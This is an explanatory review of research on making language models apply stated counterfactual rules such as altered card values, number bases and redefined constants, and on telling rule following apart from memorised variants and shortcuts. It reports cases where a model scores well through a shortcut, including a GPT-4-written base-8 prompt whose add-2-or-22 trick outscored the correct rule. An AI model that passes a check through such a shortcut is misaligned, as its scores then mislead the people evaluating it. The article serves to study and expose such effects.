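# Interventions that make language models apply stated counterfactual rules

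## What does it mean for a model to apply an altered rule?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In training, it picks up conventions from that text, such as that sums are in base 10, Python lists start counting at 0, and Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A prompt, the text that a user gives the model, can replace one of these conventions with another, but models often keep giving answers that fit the old one. *Absurd World* (2026), a benchmark of small, fully specified tasks, reports such failures specifically where explicit rules contradict learned expectations. Researchers have tried to get models to apply the new convention by changing the prompt, the activity inside the network, or the network itself.

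For example, in one card game the player must combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, built a version for language models in which the prompt states what the face cards are worth. Suppose the hand is ace, 3, king, 6, and the ace is worth 1. If J, Q and K count as 10, one solution is 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24. If one sentence of the prompt is changed so that they count as 5, the same formula equals 9, and a correct answer is 3 × (5 + 1) + 6. The new rule is stated plainly and the arithmetic is no harder, but models can still fail. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on answers alone for hands with the value 10. Its success rate was 0.00 when tested with the value 5, compared with 0.23 for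 a Qwen model with the same training.

### Rules, facts and two ways of giving a rule

The *default rule* is the rule that holds in most training text. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by treating a task as a function $f_w$ that maps an input $x$ to an output under a "world" $w$, the conditions that the task takes for granted. The number base, for example, is part of $w$. In the card game, $x$ is the hand and $w$ is the list of card values. An *altered rule* replaces part of $w$, only within the prompt, and leaves the general procedure unchanged. If the default and altered versions are equally hard, a model with a general grasp of the procedure should do about equally well on both. A gap then suggests that the model's skill is partly tied to the default.

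A rule can become the default for different reasons. Base 10 is the default because it dominates text in general, while counting face cards as 10 is a default mainly because Lin and colleagues used that value throughout their training data. An altered rule also does not have to be new. Wu and colleagues note that base-9 addition is not new to people, and they do not try to guarantee that their altered rules were absent from a model's training text.

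An altered rule also differs from a single false fact because it covers many inputs, most of which the prompt never mentions. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. They built 62,992 such prompts from 248 countries and their capitals. In each one, the model can produce the counterfactual answer by copying it from the prompt. With a card game rule such as "J, Q and K count as 5", copying the 5 is not enough. The model has to replace a king with 5 and then find a formula that works for that particular hand.

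Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, made the same distinction using "off-by-one addition", where a prompt reads 1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=? and the answer that fits the pattern is 7. They measured accuracy only on test cases whose correct answer did not appear among the example answers, which rules out copying. In their terms, copying means picking up a constant from the prompt, whereas off-by-one addition requires the function f(x) = x + 1. Experiments on false capitals can therefore show how a model resolves a conflict between its prompt and its training, but not whether it can apply a rule to a new input.

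The card game uses a *stated rule*, which is an altered rule given in words. Off-by-one addition uses a *demonstrated rule*, which the prompt shows only through worked examples. Examples can fit more than one rule. For instance, 1+1=3 and 2+2=5 fit both "add one to the sum" and "double the first number and add one", and it takes another example, such as 4+3=8, to rule out the second. Stating the rule in words avoids this ambiguity if the prompt is consistent. Chu and colleagues print a sample prompt for the variant in which J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13. Its task description gives those values, but its output template still has all three counting as 10. This mistake may be only in the printed example.

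There is some evidence that models use different internal components for stated rules and demonstrated ones. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave models the same task once as an instruction and once as a set of examples, and identified the 20 attention heads (components described below) that contributed most in each case. The two sets shared 7 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and 4 in those with 8 billion. The tasks were ordinary, such as naming a country's capital, with no default to override, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot rule out a common representation. Still, a head that matters for a demonstrated rule may do little for a stated one, and much of the evidence about how models process altered rules internally comes from demonstrations.

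### How a transformer predicts the next token

A *token* is a word or a fragment of one. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token is the *residual stream*. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so that at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and all the layer outputs so far. Part of each layer, a small network called an MLP, works on one token at a time. The other part consists of *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. A head working at token $i$ gives itself and each earlier token $j$ a weight $A_{ij}$ and writes

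$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at token $j$, the matrix $W_V$ fixes what the head extracts, and $W_O$ fixes how it writes the result. After the last layer another matrix converts the stream at the final token into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The model emits a token, adds it to the text and repeats the whole computation.

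The sentence "J, Q and K count as 5" can affect the formula only through attention heads, because no other part of the network carries information from one token to another. This makes heads an obvious place to look for the altered rule. They are also easier to study than MLPs, with which Elhage and colleagues reported much less success. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can isolate one head's contribution and see which answer it promotes. Yu and colleagues did this by converting a head's output into logits for "Warsaw" and "London" and subtracting one from the other. Among the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, a small open model, they identified one that promoted the memorised capital and another that promoted the capital in the prompt.

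### What each intervention changes

Interventions on attention heads change a head's behavior while the model runs, without changing the model's stored weights. *Ablation* removes a head's output or replaces it. Ye and colleagues ran a model on off-by-one prompts but replaced the outputs of selected heads with those the same heads produced on ordinary addition. *Amplification* multiplies a head's output or its attention weights. Yu and colleagues multiplied a head's value vectors, $W_V x_j$, by a number α. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the head's contribution, a value above 1 strengthens it, and a negative value reverses its direction.

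*Activation steering* adds a chosen vector to a model's residual stream. Davidson and colleagues made their vectors by running a model on many prompts for a task, averaging the output of each of 20 selected attention heads, and summing the averages. They added the sum to the stream about a third of the way through the model's layers. When they tested vectors made from instructions, the new prompts contained no instruction, so the vector had to supply the task whenever the model answered correctly. A vector that steers a model toward an altered rule stated in the prompt might likewise supply the rule's mapping from inputs to outputs, or it might make the model more responsive to the stated rule.

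Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the prompt, which asks the model to write intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before its answer. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including these steps. Once it has written that the hand is worth 1, 3, 5 and 6, it can search for a formula using those numbers without also having to convert the king. The card game's answer format already requires a little of this, because the model must list the numbers before the formula.

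Fine-tuning on altered variants changes the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the researcher supplies example answers, and training makes them more probable by minimising −log π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability the model gives to the reference answer y* after the prompt x. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model produces its own answers, and training raises their average reward. For example, Chu and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct formula, −1 for a legal formula that does not equal 24, and −2 for a formula with numbers that are not on the cards. Either method can train the model on one altered rule or a great many.

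Reasoning training also changes the weights, but it usually isn't aimed at altered rules. A *reasoning model* is a model that has learned to write long chains of thought, mostly through RL on problems with checkable answers. Any advantage it has on altered rules would be a by-product of working more carefully in general.

### Why a higher score is ambiguous

Suppose that a model solves almost no hands when J, Q and K count as 5, and that after one of these interventions it solves nearly all of them. This may be *rule following*, which means only that the model's answers change correctly whenever the rule in the prompt changes, including to rules on which it never trained. If J, Q and K count as 7 instead, the model should answer the hand from the opening example with 6 × (7 − 3) × 1.

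The same score can come from a *memorised variant*, a fixed new mapping that gives right answers for one altered rule regardless of the rule in the prompt. A model that has learned to treat every king as a 5 would still answer 3 × (K + 1) + 6 when the prompt sets the king's value to 7, and the formula would then equal 30 instead of 24. If every test hand uses the value 5, the score can't distinguish this model from one that applies the stated rule. Training doesn't prevent this by itself. If the sentence about face cards is the same in every training prompt, a model that ignores it can earn as much reward, or match the reference answers as well, as a model that uses it.

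A model can also score well through a *shortcut*, a simpler procedure that matches the altered rule on some inputs and fails on others. In base 8, 15 + 16 = 33, and a model could get this answer by adding in base 10 and then adding 2. This works whenever only the last column carries, but it fails on 14 + 23, which is 37 in both bases. Some inputs don't test the altered rule. For example, about a third of random four-card hands contain no face card, so their solutions are the same whatever face cards are worth. Chu and colleagues required at least one face card in every hand when they tested the changed rule.

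Low scores are hard to interpret too, because a model can understand a rule and still apply it badly. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had to decide whether all numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt gave a procedure: assume that the statement is true, scan from left to right, and switch to false at the first counterexample. This helped on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer ones. The procedure didn't conflict with the model's default behavior, which suggests that the failure was in execution.

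To separate rule following from a memorised variant, an experiment must therefore change the rule itself, either to one that was absent from training or to one that conflicts with the rule used for scoring. *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) describes a text encoder that picks an action from a menu according to a stated policy. The encoder was trained on pairs of situations that differ in one condition, such as whether a threshold is crossed, so that the correct action flips. On new rules, it answered both halves of a pair correctly 98.7% of the time, against 30% for the baseline. Even so, the paper does not call this rule following, because its experiments had not yet held the facts fixed and changed only the rule.

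## How far does stating the rule go without any further intervention?

The simplest way to get a model to use an altered rule is to state the rule in the prompt and then ask the question. The success rate of this method is the baseline for every other intervention. In early experiments the method often failed, and larger models did worse than smaller ones.

### Redefined symbols and constants

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. One of the eleven winning tasks, Xudong Shen's Redefine, gives a common symbol or word a new meaning and then asks a simple question about it. For example, a prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to 4, which fits the redefinition, and 3, which fits the usual value. Guessing would score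 50%. The task has 1,244 examples, and human annotators agreed with the intended answer on every example in the sample they checked.

Every series of models scored above chance at its smallest size and lower at its largest. Over half the series fell to chance or below at their largest size, including Chinchilla and PaLM, the two largest models in the comparison. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. The small models' scores may overstate how well they apply the rule, though. In the π example, the digit 4 appears in the prompt and the digit 3 does not, so a model that knows little about π could do well by copying from the prompt.

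Most of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, but such training did not reliably fix the problem. Another of the winning tasks requires a model to repeat a sentence exactly, including its typo. Performance on this task fell more sharply with model size in two series that were further trained on human preferences or highly rated answers.

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 newer models on a larger version of Redefine, with 15 constants and a set of measurement units. Some prompts assigned a new value, such as π = 4.5, 500 or −10. Others swapped in a different constant, such as Planck's constant for π. The questions had three levels of difficulty. For π, the models had to give its first digit, multiply it by 3, and calculate the Earth's surface area. The researchers called an answer *anchored* if it was right under the default value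 but wrong under the new one.

On the two easier levels, Llama 405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no anchored answers when responding in their own words, even when the new values were absurd, such as π = −10. Anchored answers did appear on the hardest questions, particularly after a swap. The table gives the number of anchored answers out of 15 with the most extreme redefinitions and no worked examples.

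| Model | New value, free answer | Swapped constant, free answer | Swapped constant, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Anchoring rises with size among the Llama models, but each cell has 15 questions, so one answer changes the rate by almost 7 percentage points. A model also has to know the default answer before it can anchor to it. Without any redefinition, Llama 8B answered 8 of the hardest questions correctly and Llama 405B answered 11. Stringli and colleagues say in summary that performance degrades with scale, but they also report that larger models gave more correct answers after a redefinition. Larger models made fewer errors other than giving the default answer, and default answers made up a larger share of their errors.

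The hardest questions are also open to more than one reading. "What is the Earth's surface area?" does not mention π, and a model can recall the area without calculating it. If π is redefined as −10, the intended answer is a negative area. A model that gives the usual figure may have ignored the redefinition, or it may have assumed that redefining a symbol doesn't change the Earth. The first-digit question does not have this ambiguity. On that question, the newest model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, anchored only after swaps.

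Models can also apply a supplied value only partly. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (2026) tested eight models that answer questions about images and video, and varied the physical scale supplied with each question. For four of the eight, a typical answer changed by a factor of about five when the scale changed by a factor of ten. All eight were most accurate at the nominal scale. The setting differs from rules about text, but the result shows that a model that answers wrongly under an altered rule isn't necessarily giving its default answer.

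### How one later sentence can undo a redefinition

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, studied a simpler stated rule, in which one word takes on the meaning of another. They made all 870 ordered pairs from 30 English words (ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives) and tested one model, the open Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

In the researchers' example, the prompt tells the model to interpret "letter" as if it were "mouse", then gives the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". They recorded the probability of each word as the next token, so the model had no chance to write out any reasoning. Averaged over all word pairs, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" here) from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the original word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

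The probabilities did not flip when the unfinished sentence was about putting a stamp on an envelope, where "letter" is the natural ending, so the instruction did not simply make the model swap the two words everywhere. Its output depended on both the stated rule and the sentence, across hundreds of arbitrary pairings and with no extra training, which is fairly good evidence that it used the rule. But the rule contains the word the model has to produce, so the test is closer to the false capitals described earlier than to the card game.

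In the main experiment, the researchers put another sentence between the instruction and the unfinished one. It was either an ordinary sentence, such as "The mouse eats crumbs", or the same sentence with the other word in its place, "The letter eats crumbs". Nothing in the prompt linked it to the instruction. Its effect depended on how it related to the stated rule:

| Relation | Stated rule | Later sentence | Effect on the completion |
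|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means mouse | The letter eats crumbs | Almost none |
| Contradicting | "mouse" means letter | The letter eats crumbs | Reversal |
| Competing | "letter" means mouse | The mouse eats crumbs | Reversal |
| Compatible | "mouse" means letter | The mouse eats crumbs | Weakening, but no reversal |

The contradicting sentence uses "letter" where "mouse" belongs, which implies the opposite of the stated rule. After this sentence, the probabilities were similar to those produced when the instruction itself was reversed. The result for the competing sentence is more surprising, because that sentence only uses "mouse" in its normal sense. Goworek and Dubossarsky regard it as evidence against the rule, since it expresses the idea of a mouse with the original word. But a rule about how to read "letter" does not stop "mouse" from meaning mouse, so a model that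 applied the rule literally would have had no reason to drop the rule.

A simpler explanation is that words already in a prompt become more probable. In both reversals, the more probable word is the one in the later sentence. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot exclude this effect, but it doesn't explain all the results. Without an instruction, the same sentences had little influence. "The letter eats crumbs" raised the probability of "mouse" in the cat sentence by about 5 percentage points and barely changed the probability of "letter", the word it contains. In the compatible case, the word in the later sentence became less probable.

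The test also doesn't quite match the instruction, which concerns how to interpret a word, while the score depends on which word the model produces. Someone who agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" might still write "mouse" when describing one, so the 59% is not quite a success rate. It's also unclear whether other models, or the same model with room to reason, would be affected as much.

### Instructions against repeated counterexamples

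A prompt can also contain many examples that contradict its instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) built conversations in which a user asks for one answer to every question, such as "USA". They wrote between 1 and 50 earlier replies in the model's name, all giving a different answer, such as "EU", and then tested which answer the model gave to a new question. Neither the instruction nor the pattern in the replies is an altered rule in the full sense, because the model only has to repeat a phrase.

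Thirteen models varied widely in how often they followed the instruction. Averaged over all conversation lengths and five such pairs of phrases, Llama 3.3 70B followed it 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 49%, and Qwen3 235B 1%. After three contrary replies, only six of the thirteen models still followed it in more than half of trials. General ability was a poor predictor of these results, which had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions.

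Models kept following the instruction longer when the earlier replies varied. In a second group of tests, the instruction might be to translate each question into Russian, while the earlier replies were in French. Models followed the instruction 43% of the time on average, compared with 27% for fixed phrases. To find out why, Camassa and Shiller tried two more tasks on three models. In one, the model had to read each question and reply with a single word, "science" or "humanities". In the other, it ignored the question and wrote a few sentences on a set topic. The one-word task gave results like those for fixed phrases, while the free-text task did as well as translation or better. The variety of the replies therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has to attend to the question. Answers in the card game also vary from hand to hand, so the fixed-phrase results probably overstate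 how easily contrary examples would make a model abandon a rule in that game.

Compliance also depended on the content of the instruction. Models followed an instruction to keep answering "The earth is round" 33% of the time, against 23% for "The earth is flat". For "I love being helpful" and "I hate being helpful", the rates were 32% and 18%. Most of this gap came from a few models. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to give the true or agreeable answer 87% of the time and instructions to give the opposite answer 6% of the time, whereas Llama 3.3 70B followed both at similar rates. Training can therefore make a model less likely to follow a stated instruction, even when the task needs no calculation.

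### Can a better prompt make the rule hold?

There is little direct evidence on whether firmer wording helps. Goworek and Dubossarsky tried four other wordings on 56 of their pairs, but these changed the scope of the instruction more than its force. One applied the redefinition to the rest of the conversation, and another told the model to use it whenever the word appeared. The general pattern held with all four. When the rule applied to the rest of the conversation, a later sentence could still raise a word's probability by an average of 52 percentage points. A third wording told the model to change how it interpreted the words but not how it produced them. Later sentences still shifted its completions substantially, although a model that followed this wording would have had no reason to swap the words in its output.

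Repeating the instruction has mixed effects. In some trials, Camassa and Shiller asked the model, just before the final question, to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. With this request, which restated the instruction, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 33% of trials instead of 10%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it in 14% instead of 41%. The average across all models hardly changed. The request also mentioned the contrary pattern, so these trials did not test repetition alone.

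The position of an instruction also matters. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models pairs of conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions were delivered. The models followed the first instruction 72% to 95% of the time when both were in a single message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. They almost never pointed out the conflict. If a prompt states an altered rule below a line that still assumes the default, the model may therefore apply the default without warning.

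Including examples consistent with the rule has better support. On the hardest swaps, half of the models that Stringli and colleagues tested anchored least when the prompt included worked examples of redefinitions. Asking for written steps did not generally help. The gains were modest, with an average difference of 16 percentage points between the best and worst prompting methods. Consistency alone may not be enough, since the reinforcing sentence in the mouse and letter experiment had almost no effect beyond that of the instruction. That sentence only uses the word in its new sense and does not show the model how to answer under a redefinition, as a worked example does.

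A model that fails to apply an altered rule under one prompt may still be able to apply it under another. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave the redefined word most of the probability under a bare instruction, but no longer did when the prompt included one more sentence. A researcher who tested only the longer prompt could have concluded that the model lacked the ability. Some wrong answers are also refusals to accept the redefinition rather than failed attempts to apply it. Such refusals made up an average of 56% of Llama 8B's wrong free answers to redefined constants, compared with 2% when the prompt included worked examples.

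Other failures occur after a model has taken in the instruction. Camassa and Shiller also ran Hermes-4 70B, an open model, with written reasoning, which raised its average on the fixed phrases from 2% to 68%. In one remaining failure, the model wrote that the user had asked for Russian but that the earlier replies were in French, and concluded that the user must have made a mistake. In another, it wrote that it would answer "USA" and then answered "EU". The reasoning restates the instruction correctly in both cases, although written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer.

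A low score with one prompt therefore shows only that the model did not apply the rule in that prompt. To claim more, a researcher would need to vary the wording and examples and remove any text that still reflects the default rule. The sample card-game prompt from Chu and colleagues would not meet this standard, because its output template is inconsistent. If amplifying an attention head or fine-tuning a model raises its score from 10% to 50%, a more consistent prompt might have produced part of that gain. But prompting has limits. On the 15 hardest questions, asked as multiple choice, Llama 405B still picked the default answer 14 times even though the prompt plainly stated each swap.

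## How can rule following be told apart from a memorised variant?

Even if an intervention raises a model's score on an altered rule by more than a better prompt would, the gain may come from a memorised variant or a shortcut. Finding out requires a test on which a model that follows the rule would score differently from one that does not. Several such tests exist, but none is enough by itself.

### Changing or removing the stated rule

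A *held-out rule test* uses altered rules that did not appear in training or in the data used to build the intervention. In the card game, a model that has memorised the value 5 fails when the prompt states a value of 7.

A *mismatch test* states one rule in the prompt and scores the answers by the rule used in training. For example, the prompt gives the value 7, but only formulas that use 5 count as correct. A model can score high only by ignoring the prompt. Lin and colleagues introduced these tests, which they call fake environments, to find out whether fine-tuned models had stopped reading the card values. A low score is less informative, because a model can get one either by reading the rule or by getting everything wrong. For example, their Qwen model with a success rate of 0.23 under the value 5 scored close to zero on the mismatch test.

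It helps to sort answers into those that fit the stated rule, those that fit the default or trained rule, and those that fit neither. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced a mathematical rule in each problem with a stated false one and accepted only answers that applied the false rule. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with RL scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. Three PhD students judged about 93% of a sample of the altered problems to be unambiguous, so faulty problems probably explain little of the drop. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model recites what it has memorised, and describe a response that keeps the usual order of operations after the prompt has changed it. But accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the wrong answers followed the usual rule and how many were ordinary mistakes.

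The researcher can also remove the stated rule from the prompt and check for a *return to the default rule*. If the prompt doesn't mention a number base, a model that follows rules should go back to base 10, whereas a model that has memorised base 8 will keep using it. This check is particularly useful for activation steering, because a vector that supplies the altered mapping would still produce altered answers when the prompt contains no rule. The check works best when the default is clear, as it is with base 10. In a card game prompt that gives no values, the face cards could reasonably count as 10 each or as 11, 12 and 13.

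A model can pass this check without applying the stated rule if it has learned to respond to a trigger, for example by counting face cards as 5 whenever the prompt mentions their value. The table shows how four hypothetical models would score after training with the value 5, assuming that every hand contains a face card and the models make no arithmetic errors.

| Value the model gives a king | Prompt says 5, scored by 5 | Held-out: prompt says 7, scored by 7 | Mismatch: prompt says 7, scored by 5 | Return: no value stated, scored by 10 |
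|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the prompt states, otherwise 10 | High | High | Low | High |
| Always 5 | High | Low | High | Low |
| 5 if the prompt states any value, otherwise 10 | High | Low | High | High |
| Always 10 | Low | Low | Low | High |

### How different should a held-out rule be?

Success on a single held-out rule is weak evidence of rule following if that rule is close to the trained ones. Lin and colleagues built one training set with several combinations of card values, including J = 7, Q = 8 and K = 9. One of their held-out rules set all three cards to 7. The model had already seen a jack count as 7, so it only had to extend this value to the queen and king. Setting all three to 12 is a stricter test, because no card in training had a value above 10.

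Wu and colleagues found that accuracy in some tasks depended on how far the rule was from the default. GPT-4's chord fingerings for guitars and ukuleles with altered tunings generally became less accurate as the tuning moved further from the standard one. In arithmetic, how common a base was mattered more than how close it was to 10. All four models they tested did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. A rule that researchers keep out of fine-tuning may therefore still be familiar to the model from its original training text.

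In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues used ordinary benchmark problems from mathematics and healthcare, with no altered rules. They trained models with RL on 2,000 similar problems and then tested them on five groups of problems that were progressively less similar. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.25 percentage points over its untrained version on the most similar group and lost 2.5 points on the least similar. Each group had only 80 problems, so the loss amounts to about two problems, but the gain shrank with each less similar group. Testing only the most similar groups would have shown a clear benefit.

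One remedy is to generate a new rule for every test item. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) includes a task with a stated rule that switches the capitals of two countries, A and B. The prompt gives half of the result, that A's capital is now B's usual one, and the model must supply B's new capital. The correct answer is A's usual capital, which does not appear in the prompt and changes with each pair of countries, so memorising a fixed list of altered capitals would not help. However, the form of the question never changes. It is always about the second country, so even with new rules a model could succeed through a shortcut, by naming the usual capital of whichever country comes first.

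The held-out rule and the trained one must also give different answers on the test inputs. For example, 23 + 14 = 37 in bases 8, 9 and 10, so a model that has memorised base-8 addition gets this sum right when the prompt specifies base 9.

### Sorting base-8 sums by case

Number bases are useful for studying shortcuts because it's possible to work out exactly how the altered answers differ from the default ones. Take two numerals with two digits each and add them first in base 10 and then in base 8. Whenever a column carries in base 8, it loses 8 and the next column gains 1. If we read the result as an ordinary decimal number, a carry from the units column changes it by −8 + 10 = 2, and a carry from the second column changes it by −80 + 100 = 20. The difference between the two sums is therefore

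$$S_8 - S_{10} = 2c_0 + 20c_1,$$

where $c_0$ is 1 if the units column carries in base 8 and 0 if it does not, and $c_1$ is the same for the second column. This gives four cases. The last column of the table is each case's share of all 3,136 possible pairs of two-digit base-8 numerals.

| Columns that carry | Example | Base-10 sum | Base-8 sum | Difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
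| Neither | 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 0 | 24% |
| Units only | 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 2 | 13% |
| Second only | 41 + 52 | 93 | 113 | 20 | 32% |
| Both | 57 + 36 | 93 | 115 | 22 | 30% |

Suppose a model adds in base 10 and always adds 22 to the result. If every sum in the test set carries in both columns, the model scores 100%. On a random sample of all pairs it scores about 30%, which could look like a partial grasp of base 8. Scoring each of the four combinations of carries separately shows that the model gets every sum right in one case and every sum wrong in the other three. A model that adds in base 8 but makes occasional mistakes would make them in all four cases.

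Wu and colleagues left out sums that are the same in both bases, because these cannot show whether a model has stopped using base 10. But only these sums can show whether a model adjusts its answer when no adjustment is needed. A model that always added 22 to the base-10 sum would be right for 40% of the remaining pairs.

A similar shortcut arose in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (Ye, Axmed and colleagues, 2023), where GPT-4 wrote and revised prompts for an older model, text-davinci-003, from worked examples. In one condition, GPT-4 wasn't told that the sums were in base 8, and it came up with a prompt that told the model to add 2 to the ordinary sum if both numbers were below 50, and 22 otherwise. This rule gives the right answers for 25 + 16 and 57 + 36, but the wrong ones for 60 + 16 (98) and 41 + 52 (115). Prompts with shortcuts of this kind scored 37% on average, while a prompt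 that correctly asked for base-8 addition scored 17%, or 28% after GPT-4 had improved it. A researcher who chose between these prompts by accuracy would have picked the wrong rule. GPT-4 inferred the shortcut from examples, but text-davinci-003 received it in words, so text-davinci-003 may have been following its instructions faithfully.

How to divide the sums depends on which shortcut the researcher suspects. Ye, Jia and Ren, who also used a demonstrated rule, divided them by which digits of the base-10 answer have to change. Converting the answer to base 8 adds 2 in both 13 + 35, which goes from 48 to 50, and 25 + 16, which goes from 41 to 43. A model that edits the last digit without carrying would fail only on the first. They found both missing and unnecessary adjustments. Their cases cover only two-digit answers, which excludes sums such as 41 + 52, whose base-8 answer has three digits.

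The same kind of analysis works for rules outside arithmetic. Wu and colleagues asked models to run programs in an invented version of Python where list indices start at 1. A model could subtract 1 from every index and run the program as ordinary Python. This works for lists but fails for dictionaries, which look items up by key rather than position.

Error analysis by case cannot rule out a memorised variant. A model that applied the equation above to every sum would be right in all four cases but might be unable to add in any other base. For a base $b$ below 10, the difference is $(10-b)(c_0+10c_1)$, so the possible differences in base 9 are 0, 1, 10 and 11. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints a response that correctly adds 66 and 50 in base 7 to get 146, 30 more than the ordinary sum. A model that had learned only the differences for base 8 would answer 136. A good test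 therefore varies the base as well as the columns that carry.

### Separating the rule from the work it requires

A model may read an altered rule correctly and still fail because the rule makes the task harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have more digits on average than sums in base 10, and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. In the card game, one Qwen model trained on several card values solved 71% of hands when J, Q and K counted as 5, but only 9% when they counted as 12. The same model solved only 3% of hands when Lin and colleagues left the face-card values alone and included a number between 14 and 19. Unfamiliar numbers were enough to make it fail, so the result for 12 doesn't show that it ignored the rule.

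Lin and colleagues separated these problems by scoring *rule validity* as well as task success. In the card game, a response is valid if it uses the stated card values in a legal formula, whether or not the formula equals 24. If a king counts as 5 and the hand is ace, 3, king, 6, the formula 1 + 3 + 5 + 6 is valid but unsuccessful. The formula 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 equals 24 but is invalid because it counts the king as 10. A model with high validity and low success is probably using the stated rule but failing to find a solution. But a model that always counts a king as 5 would also have high validity on this hand, so the researcher still has to change the rule to tell the two apart.

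Validity can also be too easy to achieve. Lin and colleagues also used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, and replaced the commands up, down, left and right with the numbers 1 to 4. They counted any of the four numbers as valid, so a model that confused which number meant which direction would still have perfect validity. That score would show only that the model had stopped using the old commands.

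A *comprehension check* asks an easier question that depends on the same altered rule. For number bases, Wu and colleagues asked for the number that follows a given one. Half of the given numbers ended in the base's highest digit, which requires a carry, and half ended in 0, which doesn't. In base 8, for example, 20 follows 17 and 21 follows 20. If a model passes the check but fails at addition, it probably understood the rule and failed to apply it to the harder task. Failing the check is harder to interpret because the check is itself a small task.

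Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a model uses the rule in the main task, either. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code that drew an object upside down or rotated, along with a straight line as the check. GPT-4 placed the line correctly in the printed examples, but in some of them it didn't transform the object, such as a house or a penguin.

Another check asks a model to recognise a correct answer instead of producing one. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) gave models two worked solutions to the same sum, one correct in base 9 and the other in base 10, and asked which was right. One example adds 5 and 8 in the units column and 7 and 4 in the next, which gives 134 in base 9 and 123 in base 10. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly more than 60% of the time for base 10 but only 20% for base 9. Guessing would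 give about 50%, so the low score suggests that GPT-4 favoured the familiar answer. A more elaborate prompt raised accuracy above 90% for both bases. This task removes much of the calculation, but a model could recognise the right answer and still be unable to compute it.

Researchers can also help the model with the difficult step. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. The prompt stated the new order of the letters and gave a worked example of the pattern, such as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Critics had taken failures on such puzzles as a sign that models rely on familiar material. Webb and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was failing to count positions in the new alphabet. When they let it run code, it used the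 code to find those positions and performed about as well as people did.

This result supports their explanation, but some of the improvement may have come from written reasoning rather than code. The model had to give only an answer in the condition without code, whereas it usually wrote out its reasoning as well when it used code. A cleaner comparison would have allowed written reasoning in both conditions and code in only one.

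Another approach is to keep the task the same and vary how strongly the context favors the wrong answer. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) does this with AI agents that have a memory of past examples, which is closer to a demonstrated rule than to a stated one. The examples all suggest the same concept. Each test question changes a single factor so that the concept may no longer apply, and different versions of the question make the misleading association more or less attractive. If errors increase as the association becomes more attractive, extra difficulty is unlikely to explain them, because the task has not changed. The same design could be applied to altered card values by keeping the hand and its stated values fixed while adding more text that mentions the old values.

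### Looking inside the model

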